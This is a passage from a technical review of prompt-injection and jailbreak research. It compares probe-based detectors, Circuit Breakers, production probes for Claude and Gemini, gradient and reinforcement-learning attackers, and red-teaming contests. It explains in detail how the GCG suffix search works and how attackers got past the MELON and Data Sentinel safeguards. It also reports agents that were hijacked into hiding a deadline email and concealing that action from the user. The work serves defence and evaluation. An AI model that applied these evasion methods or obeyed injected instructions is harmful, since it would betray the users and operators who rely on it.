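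Their results are AUROC values, the same measure as the AUC in the experiments on roles. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless prompts score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, unsuccessful attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, unsuccessful attacks |
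|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the task to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Activations just before the reply | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | How much the outside text resembles system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related words the model is close to producing | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
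| PIShield | Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts, and much worse with unsuccessful ones. On both models, PIShield was better at separating unsuccessful attacks from harmless prompts than successful ones. PIShield's probe is trained on pairs of clean and injected prompts, so it learns to detect the presence of an injection. A blatant order to ignore all previous instructions is easy to detect, and may be easy for the model to refuse for the same reason. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside text as it starts to reply, and a model has to draw on an injection to obey it.

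Detecting that an injection is present is therefore different from detecting that it is working, and a single overall score can hide the difference. On Gemma, PIShield had an overall AUROC of 0.935 and Attention Tracker only 0.707, mainly because 72% of the attacks failed. A developer who compared only these scores would choose PIShield, even though Attention Tracker did better on the attacks that could have done damage.

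Qin and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Tembey cite, found a similar difference when they trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether they would succeed. The detection probe had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The probe trained on outcomes reached 0.953.

Gupta and Tembey point out that successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording, length or type, which could explain part of the pattern. They had to adapt all five methods to one prompt layout, and their attackers never tried to fool the detectors. Even with the best AUROC in the table, 0.949, a company would face a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. If the scores of attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about half of the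 attacks when set to flag 1% of harmless documents.

### Recognising an attack without resisting it

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the exposure probe in the table. The researchers ran eight open-weight models as agents on AgentDojo and labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. They trained a probe for each model on eight combinations of task suite, attack and system prompt, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3), and the probes' AUROCs were between 0.934 and 0.979. The researchers chose the layer for each probe by its result on this test, which inflates the figures somewhat.

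Dong and colleagues also found the signal in two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The signal therefore did not come from training against attacks.

The researchers examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns that contained an injection and that the probe had flagged. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, in 47.0% of these turns the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but the model still took an action the researchers class as non-defensive. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. The 47.0% is not an attack success rate, because an action can lack any precaution without achieving what the attacker wanted.

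Dong and colleagues tried to close the gap by using the probe as a trigger. When its score passes 0.5, the software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. On some of the hardest combinations in AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate per trial from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Of the six models tested, gpt-oss-20b had the highest remaining rate, 7.0%, down from 44.0%.

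Most of this protection came from the added reasoning. When Dong and colleagues added it at every turn, without consulting the probe, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell almost as far, to 3.6%. But the model then completed only 54.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65.6% with no safeguard and 69.1% when they added reasoning only at the turns the probe flagged. The probe was useful because it avoided adding reasoning during harmless work. Its advantage over simpler measures varied by model. A written reminder attached to every tool result reduced the success rate to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B, with about as many ordinary tasks completed, but only to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B.

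These were static attacks. In a separate test, the researchers had a language model rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent. The probes still separated these injections from harmless tool results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4 31B. The attacker kept any version that hijacked the agent, whether or not it lowered the probe's score. The result is therefore good evidence that making an attack more effective does not by itself hide it from a probe, but weaker evidence about attackers who try to avoid the probe.

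### Probes that learn the wrong difference

For their comparison, Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo, as the probe's designers had, but tested it on single prompts in another layout. Its overall AUROC was only 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. They also used different models from the designers, so the layout may not explain the whole drop. But a probe learns whatever best distinguishes the attacks in its training data from the harmless texts, and that may have little to do with attacks. If every harmless example were an office email and every attack a web page, a probe that only recognised web pages would get a perfect score.

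*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. Several of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless texts, so recognising the dataset is often enough to get the answer right. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time.

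The dataset most relevant to a mail assistant is a collection of harmless office emails from the company Enron. The probe judged 99.2% of them correctly when its training data included other Enron emails. Without those emails in training, it judged 82.6% correctly, wrongly flagging more than one in six. Results for attacks were also hard to predict. When a dataset called InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its injections, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

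Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One was to delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This made the probe 1.75 percentage points less accurate overall and 34.4 points less accurate on InjecAgent, which suggests that the features that identify datasets overlap with those that identify attacks. Fomin also looked for features that lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. These made up 28% of the 50 most influential features on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. Switching them off on Llama hardly changed the AUROC, so Fomin does not attribute the gap to them.

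Text filters also have trouble with unfamiliar data, and Fomin's probe compared well with some of them. At a cautious threshold, it caught 53.1% of indirect injections from datasets left out of its training, with false alarms on 3.7% of harmless texts. LlamaGuard, a text filter designed mainly to catch harmful requests, caught 27.4%, with false alarms on 3.0%. At a rate of 3.7%, the company whose agents read a million documents would still get about 37,000 false alarms.

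A probe can also learn a shortcut from the way researchers construct the attacks. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a model that works from screenshots of web pages. Their probe separated pages with a malicious banner from ordinary pages with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, keeping its position, size, font and colour. The probe separated these pages from ordinary ones just as well, but its AUC for malicious banners against gibberish ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing. It did rank malicious banners above plain coloured rectangles (0.990) and, less reliably, above banners with harmless instructions (0.718). The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it, though it may also have been somewhat sensitive to what the writing meant.

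Li and colleagues also tested injections in the page's underlying text and in tool results, where their probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that did not use the activations reached 1.000 in both cases. It used the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the same prompt without an attack. The last of these identifies the attacks by itself, because only the attacked prompts were longer. No real system would have that information, so the perfect score shows a flaw in the test, not a better detector. The study covers one model and 80 tasks, and the 20 tasks in the test set are too few to show that the probe ignored meaning altogether.

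Dong and colleagues reply that shortcuts matter most when training data is scarce. As they gave their Qwen3-8B probe more examples, it came to perform as well on new attacks as on the training data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks. The probe is therefore unlikely to depend heavily on quirks of AgentDojo, but it could still rely on a feature common to all injection benchmarks, which would carry over equally well. The researchers also compared the probes' scores with the models' answers to 128 statements about the input. On two of the eight models, the scores most closely matched the answers to the statement that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. A probe that relied on the presence of such a directive would also flag a harmless email asking for replies in French.

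### Training the internal state itself

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did not add a detector to an unchanged model, but trained models so that their internal processing breaks down when they begin a forbidden answer. They argued that the internal states needed to produce such an answer do not depend on how the user got the model to start it, so a safeguard that acts on those states should work against any jailbreak. They called theirs "attack-agnostic".

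The training uses two sets of examples. One contains forbidden answers, often without the requests that led to them. The other contains ordinary conversations, along with refusals if the model already refuses some requests. For a forbidden answer, the penalty is max(0, cos(h₀, h)), where h₀ is the original model's list of activations and h is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they are no longer useful. For ordinary text, the penalty is the distance ‖h₀ − h‖, which keeps the new activations close to the old ones. A cookery assistant trained this way could start dictating the forbidden marmalade recipe and then produce nonsense.

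Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over ten conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% in their designers' tests on Llama 3 8B, with hardly any loss of general ability. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, July 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a white-box attack that altered the numbers representing the input. Schwinn cautioned that this might not carry over to realistic attacks, since a user can only type text. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% on HarmBench with text written by an attacker trained through reinforcement learning.

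Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of examples. Circuit Breakers needs few examples of attacks, but it needs examples of forbidden answers, and it changes the internal states that those examples produce. An attacker who keeps rewording a request may find a version that leads to a harmful answer through states the training did not change. Optimised attacks can also evade detectors that read the internal state without changing it.

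### Probes in production

Companies have had more success with probes as the first stage of a larger system. Cunningham and colleagues tested four jailbreak defences at Anthropic. In the last of these, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a text filter built from a smaller Claude model. Whether the system then stops the reply depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the filter.

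The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, which the probe should not learn to flag. Training therefore gives most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest. Training also averages the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that a high score on one odd token cannot cut off a harmless reply.

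During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the filter, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm from the probe usually uses only a little extra computing time, so the developer can set its threshold low. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

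Attackers found one serious weakness in this system, which took 30 hours of work. The contests revealed too few weaknesses to show that it is more secure than the earlier two-stage system, which had a small text filter in place of the probe. It clearly needs less computing, about one-eighth as much. Anthropic also says that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Attackers faced the probe and the filter together, so this claim could not be tested separately.

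The probe almost matched the text filter on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier contests, and the two together did better than either alone. They made different mistakes, perhaps because the filter reads the text while the probe reads the guarded model's internal state as it processes that text.

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed the probes now in public versions of Gemini. A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short harmful request in a long input barely raises the average. If ten tokens score 10 and the other 99,990 score 0, the average is 0.001. This kind of probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Using the highest score anywhere in the input solved that problem but could cause false alarms, because a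 long harmless input has many chances to trigger one. One such design flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The researchers settled on a probe that takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest of these averages.

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini 2.5 Flash model prompted to act as a filter.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter |
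|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long inputs | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model had rewritten | 42.5% | 20.7% |

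The probe was better than the filter at catching known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They had the best results when the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cannot correct every mistake by the probe, because an attack the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Gemini.

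## Comparisons of attackers who know the internals with attackers who do not

Anthropic and Google keep the weights of Claude and Gemini on their own servers, so outsiders cannot inspect what the probes in those models respond to. They can inspect every number that an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen computes. If this access makes attacks much stronger, keeping weights private is a safeguard, and white-box tests, which give attackers this access, exaggerate the danger to closed models.

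Many published figures don't isolate the effect of knowing a model's internals, because the attackers being compared differ in more than that knowledge. In the test of DefensiveTokens, for example, a gradient attack succeeded far more often than handwritten injections. The gradient attack used the model's weights, but it also revised its text repeatedly, while the handwritten injections stayed the same. In a fair comparison, both attackers can revise their text, and they differ only in what they know about the model.

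### How gradients choose the tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix. To get a recipe from the cookery assistant with the marmalade ban, the attacker picks an opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is how to make marmalade", and searches for a suffix that makes this opening likely, since a refusal seldom follows it. The search is meant to reduce the loss L = −log p, where p is the model's probability of producing that opening. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

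With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and changing a single token offers 20 × 100,000, or two million, options. GCG uses the model's weights to narrow these options. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps, from which it picks 512 at random. It runs the model on all 512, makes the swap that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps of 512 queries as typical, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one short suffix.

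The suffix usually looks like gibberish. Its effect depends on how a particular network happens to respond to particular tokens, so one might expect it to fail on any other network. Asking for the marmalade recipe as part of a story about a jam factory, by contrast, requires no gradients, only a model that understands the request.

In 2023, a suffix computed on one model often worked on others too. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on commercial models with 388 forbidden requests. At least one of four suffixes worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's output, which may explain some of the success on OpenAI's models. In one run, the later optimization steps fitted the suffix more closely to the open models and made it less effective on the others.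 One of the researchers also reworded the readable part of the prompt for the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of those requests then worked.

### Random swaps in place of gradients

In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues tested how much gradients contribute to GCG by comparing it with a version that chose its 512 candidates at random, using the same starting suffixes and number of steps. Over 50 examples in which the attacker wanted the model to print a fixed word, gradients gave no clear advantage. A single run could favour either version by a wide margin, but the differences shrank towards zero when the researchers averaged up to five runs per example.

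Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found similar results with agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In two of AgentDojo's four settings, random swaps hijacked Qwen3 4B in about 33% of runs, compared with about 25% for gradient-guided swaps.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can't reliably predict the effect of replacing one token with another, which is a large change. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with attacks on image classifiers, where a program can alter each pixel slightly. Gradient attacks consistently did better than people on images, but people still did better than programs on text at the time of the paper.

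The random version of GCG still needs to know how likely the model was to give the chosen reply. Some companies used to reveal such probabilities to customers, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) showed how an attacker could use them in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They put each forbidden request into a long handwritten template and added 25 tokens. At each step, a program changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. Each run was limited to 10,000 steps.

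On Llama 2 7B, the template alone never worked on the 50 test requests. Adding random search raised the attack success rate to 50%, and starting the search from suffixes that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. An earlier test of GCG on the same model had reached 54%. The comparison with GCG is uneven because the newer method also used a handwritten template, but that method reached 100% on GPT-4o as well, whose weights are private. Probabilities were not available for Claude models, so the researchers used a feature that let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

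### An attack built around attention

Gradients may be more useful to an attacker who optimizes something other than the probability of a particular reply. Pandya and colleagues designed the ASTRA attack to defeat StruQ and SecAlign, the training method behind MetaSecAlign. They reasoned that a model would follow the injected instruction if it were the only text in the input. ASTRA therefore searches for tokens that draw the model's attention to that instruction and away from the rest of the input.

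For a single attention head, the loss is 1 − Σaⱼ, where aⱼ is the share of attention that token j of the injected instruction receives just before the model replies, and the sum covers all the instruction's tokens. If the instruction gets 30% of the head's attention, the loss is 0.7. Some heads affect the reply much more than others, so the attack uses gradients to measure how strongly each head influences the target word, and ignores the least influential 75%. It runs 350 steps on the attention loss and then 150 steps of ordinary GCG.

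The table gives attack success rates on 40 examples protected by SecAlign, with the same number of steps for both attacks.

| Protected model | Added tokens | GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

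Attackers who used the architecture succeeded on between three and 17 more of the 40 examples. The large jump on Llama between 20 and 25 tokens probably has more to do with the tokens' position than their number. The first 20 tokens all came after the injected instruction, and the extra five came before it. Hofer and colleagues compared the two arrangements on Qwen3 4B. Attacks with 30 tokens split between both sides of the instruction succeeded in about 14% of runs, compared with about 3% when all 30 came after it.

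SecAlign's designers found that GCG almost never worked against it. When Pandya and colleagues ran GCG with the same budget of 20 tokens, it succeeded 12.5% and 32.5% of the time, so some of the apparent robustness came from how the designers ran the attack.

ASTRA's assumptions favor the attacker. The attacker knows the entire prompt, including the user's request, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The attacker also only has to make the reply start with one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent call a tool with the right details. The attack takes about twice as long as GCG. The results show only that one use of the weights is better than another, not whether an attacker without the weights could have done as well.

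### Attackers who see only the replies

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP on 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. TAP is a search method like the one Nasr and colleagues used, in which one language model writes injections and another scores the results. On Qwen3 4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs and GCG in 24.1%, although only GCG used the model's weights. TAP also took less time to attack one task, about 0.6 hours compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor.

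TAP did better without the weights in this comparison partly because a much more capable model, GPT-5, wrote its injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote a separate injection for each task, TAP's success rate fell to 36.6%, still well above GCG's 23.0%. When GPT-5-mini had to write one injection for many tasks, the rate fell to 10.7%, below GCG's 24.1%.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, by Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), describes an attacker that learns from even less information. RL-Hammer trains a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite injected requests. The model writes eight versions of each request, and each version gets a reward of 1 if the target performs the right action with the right details, and 0 otherwise. Training then converts each reward r to a score, (r − mean)/standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If one version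 succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, and the attacker learns to write more like the successful one. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing from them.

To attack well-defended models, Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, with partial credit for hijacking only one of them. An attacker trained on the easy target alone never succeeded on GPT-4o, but one trained on both succeeded in 98 of 100 test cases.

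The next table compares attack success rates for gradient attacks and attacks that use only the target's responses.

| Target | GCG | Attack without weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.1% | 45.2% (TAP) | Hofer and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 100% (RL-Hammer) | Wen and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 21% | 98% (RL-Hammer) | Wen and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 99% (RL-Hammer) | Wen and colleagues |

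The attacker in the last row had trained on the 8B version of MetaSecAlign but not on the larger one. A simple filter for improbable text flagged 85% of GCG's injections and none of RL-Hammer's, which read as ordinary sentences.

These results probably make gradient attacks look worse than they are. On unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, GCG did hardly better than the plain injection it started from (31%) and worse than a handwritten one (46%), so Wen and colleagues may not have used it as effectively as possible. Nasr and colleagues tried both kinds of attack against the safeguard RPO, and the gradient attack was almost as successful as the one trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's test was also fairly easy, because the agent had only two tools and the attacker wanted it to use one of them. On AgentDojo, which offers more tools, RL-Hammer hijacked GPT-4o in 51% of cases, though GPT-4o carried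 out only 63% of the same instructions even when the user gave them directly.

In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramer explain why methods developed for jailbreaks often do poorly at prompt injection. A jailbreak can make gradual progress as the model becomes more willing to comply, but an injection has to produce a specific tool call with the correct details, and random attempts almost never do. Their attacker learns from comparisons between candidates instead of from success alone. It had a smaller query budget than RL-Hammer and much less access to the target's environment and tasks. It succeeded in 21.88% of cases against MetaSecAlign 70B, while template attacks always failed.

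Newer training may help models resist attackers of this kind. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a user wants to open a recipe for blueberry scones and the page contains a request to transfer money. After 20 rounds of training, the RL-Hammer attack succeeded against the original Llama 3.1 8B but failed against a version with the new training. A single case is weak evidence of how often the new training would stop such attacks.

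An attacker who has a model's weights can also use every method available to one who does not, so having them is never a disadvantage. The comparisons show that gradients, as researchers currently use them, add little to a good search through ordinary-language prompts. No study here gave the same strong attacker both gradients and that kind of search and measured the difference.

### What happens on larger models

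Hofer and colleagues computed GCG's tokens only on models with four billion parameters, then tried the finished text on larger ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that optimisation-based attacks are less effective on larger, more recent models. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it did not test tokens computed on the larger models themselves.

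The injections in this test were selected because they had worked on Qwen3 4B. Those written for a single task succeeded in 61.3% of runs on that model, 24.7% on Qwen3 32B and 24.4% on Qwen3 235B. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in less than 2%. Success fell much more between companies than between sizes of Qwen, which suggests that differences in training matter more than size. Injections made using gradients from a large recent model might succeed more often. The best direct evidence about size is that GCG succeeded 21% of the time on the 8B version of MetaSecAlign and 5% on the 70B version.

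GPT-5 also resisted most attacks by TAP, which writes its injections in ordinary language. TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs, although with four attempts at each task combination it found at least one working injection for 30% of them. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, and an injection in a document cannot reply. But RL-Hammer, after training against GPT-5, succeeded in 72% of its simpler test cases. Attacks in ordinary language do not transfer to every model either. An attacker trained only against GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5.

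### Knowing the safeguard instead of the model

Attackers may know nothing about a model's weights and still know how its safeguard works, perhaps because the designers published a paper about it.

MELON, one of the two safeguards in Nasr and colleagues' study that depend on a secret, runs the model twice. Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to find the date of the gardening club's meeting, and the club's email contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger. In the first run, the model works normally and MELON records its tool calls. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. The new request doesn't involve the calendar, so if the model tries to send it again, the instruction must have come from the email. Because MELON compares only tool calls, it would miss an injection that changes only the model's written reply,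 such as one that asks for a limerick.

The search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON's design. By trial and error, it found injections that worked in the real run but not in the second run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker MELON's paper and code. The attacker soon wrote conditional injections, which told the model to ignore the instruction if it was only summarising a file. This raised the success rate to 95%.

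A developer could defeat an injection that mentions summaries by replacing the summary with a different request, or by choosing a request at random each time. An attacker who can guess what the user wants could then write an injection that applies only when the model is looking for, for example, the date of a meeting, which would work whatever the hidden request was.

Data Sentinel uses a secret key to check text before the main model sees it. A detector model is told to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector repeats the key, the software treats the text as safe. Otherwise, the text has presumably diverted the detector. Its designers trained the detector so that injections would easily divert it, and reported that it missed almost no injections.

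Nasr and colleagues got past the detector in every case without learning the key. Their attacker's text redefined the task instead of ordering the model to abandon it, turning a question about the mood of a message into one about whether the message was spam. A harmless equivalent would be a note in the gardening club's email explaining that a "cheerful" message is one that mentions a library. The detector still repeats its key, because nothing in the note conflicts with that instruction, but the main model answers the attacker's question. The main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no safeguard.

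Data Sentinel's key only stops an attacker from faking the detector's answer, which the attacker did not need to do. A cipher's key, by contrast, protects a message because nobody can read the message without it.

### Seeing the target's reasoning

Some companies hide a model's written reasoning from users. That reasoning could give an attacker useful hints. If an injection in an email fails, the model's reply may contain only an ordinary summary of the email, while the reasoning may show that the model detected the injected instruction and why it did not follow it.

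Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. The table shows resistance, the share of 100 scenarios in which the attacker's first 150 attempts all failed.

| Target | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 92% |

Resistance was lower for all four models when the attacker could see their reasoning, but the two-point differences could easily be due to chance, as could part of the 12-point difference. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon sometimes succeeded when its reasoning was visible but never when it was hidden. Using a more capable attacker lowered resistance more than showing the reasoning did. With the reasoning hidden, switching to Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 34%.

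### What secrecy buys

Keeping a model's weights private completely prevents one kind of attack, changing the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can retrain their copy on the kinds of answers it used to refuse, or remove parts of the network it needs to refuse. Rando and colleagues note that this allows stronger attacks than prompts do, because the attacker does not have to preserve the model's other abilities. Filters don't help, because the attacker can run the copy without them. But the changes affect only that copy, so they would not make a company's mail assistant follow instructions in someone else's email.

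For attacks that use only text, private weights matter mainly because they determine where the attacker can practise. An attacker who has the weights can run all of GCG's 256,000 evaluations on their own computer. RL-Hammer's training used about 99,000 attacks, with eight attempts at each of 310 requests in each of 40 rounds. If the target is a closed model, all of these have to go through the company's servers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the company might notice and ban the attacker. Practising on an open model instead is unreliable. Their Llama-trained attacker, for example, failed on GPT-4o.

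This protection is limited too, because a company could easily overlook the attacker's queries among its ordinary traffic, especially if they came from several accounts. The search attacks used by Nasr and colleagues needed at most 800 queries per scenario. None of these studies measured how often companies detect this kind of repeated querying.

A secret design gives weaker protection because the attacker can learn a lot from how the safeguard behaves. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies, so developers need to test the design against attackers who know it. MELON stopped the attacker in 24% of scenarios before the attacker read the paper and in 5% afterwards, and only the second figure would hold after a leak.

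## Red-teaming contests and trained attackers

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, is the usual way to look for attacks that a safeguard's designers did not foresee. Contests with cash prizes bring in hundreds of attackers at once, and AI companies now also train language models to attack systems. The companies then train their products on the attacks that worked, which helps only if the products also become more robust to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

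### People and a search program on the same tasks

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest alongside their automated attacks on 12 safeguards. More than 500 people took part. Each challenge paired a user's task from AgentDojo with a goal for the attacker, and participants wrote the injection. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a safeguard might be running. They paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge and $8,000 to the overall winner.

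The search attack was also tested on 29 of these combinations of task, model and safeguard. It succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran once and its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. So a good automated attack in 2025 was roughly as strong as one committed person. The crowd probably did better because its members had different ideas.

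Nasr and colleagues also ran each challenge with and without the safeguard. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text should not make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference presumably comes from who entered each challenge and what they had already learned. With MELON, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The success rates per attempt in all the contests below also depend on the attackers as well as the safeguard.

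### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 of the attempts, or about 3%, succeeded.

The security firm Gray Swan then ran a contest devoted to indirect prompt injection, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%.

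In each scenario, the attacker controls part of one piece of outside material. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action always resembles the agent's normal work. In most scenarios, the attacker also has to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack, since many users read only that reply. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the reply.

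The attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They could read the whole conversation beforehand, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could test an injection before submitting it for judging. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. But each injection got only one turn, so the attacker could not follow up.

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because an attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent's reply also hid the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of the cases where it acted, which implies it acted in roughly 2% of attempts.

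Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted, and Opus 4.5 in 13. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, the probability of a scenario remaining unbroken after 324 attempts would have been 0.995³²⁴, or about 20%. About seven of the 37 would then have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Participants could choose where to focus, which may account for some of the difference, but Opus was probably quite weak in a few situations and very strong in most.

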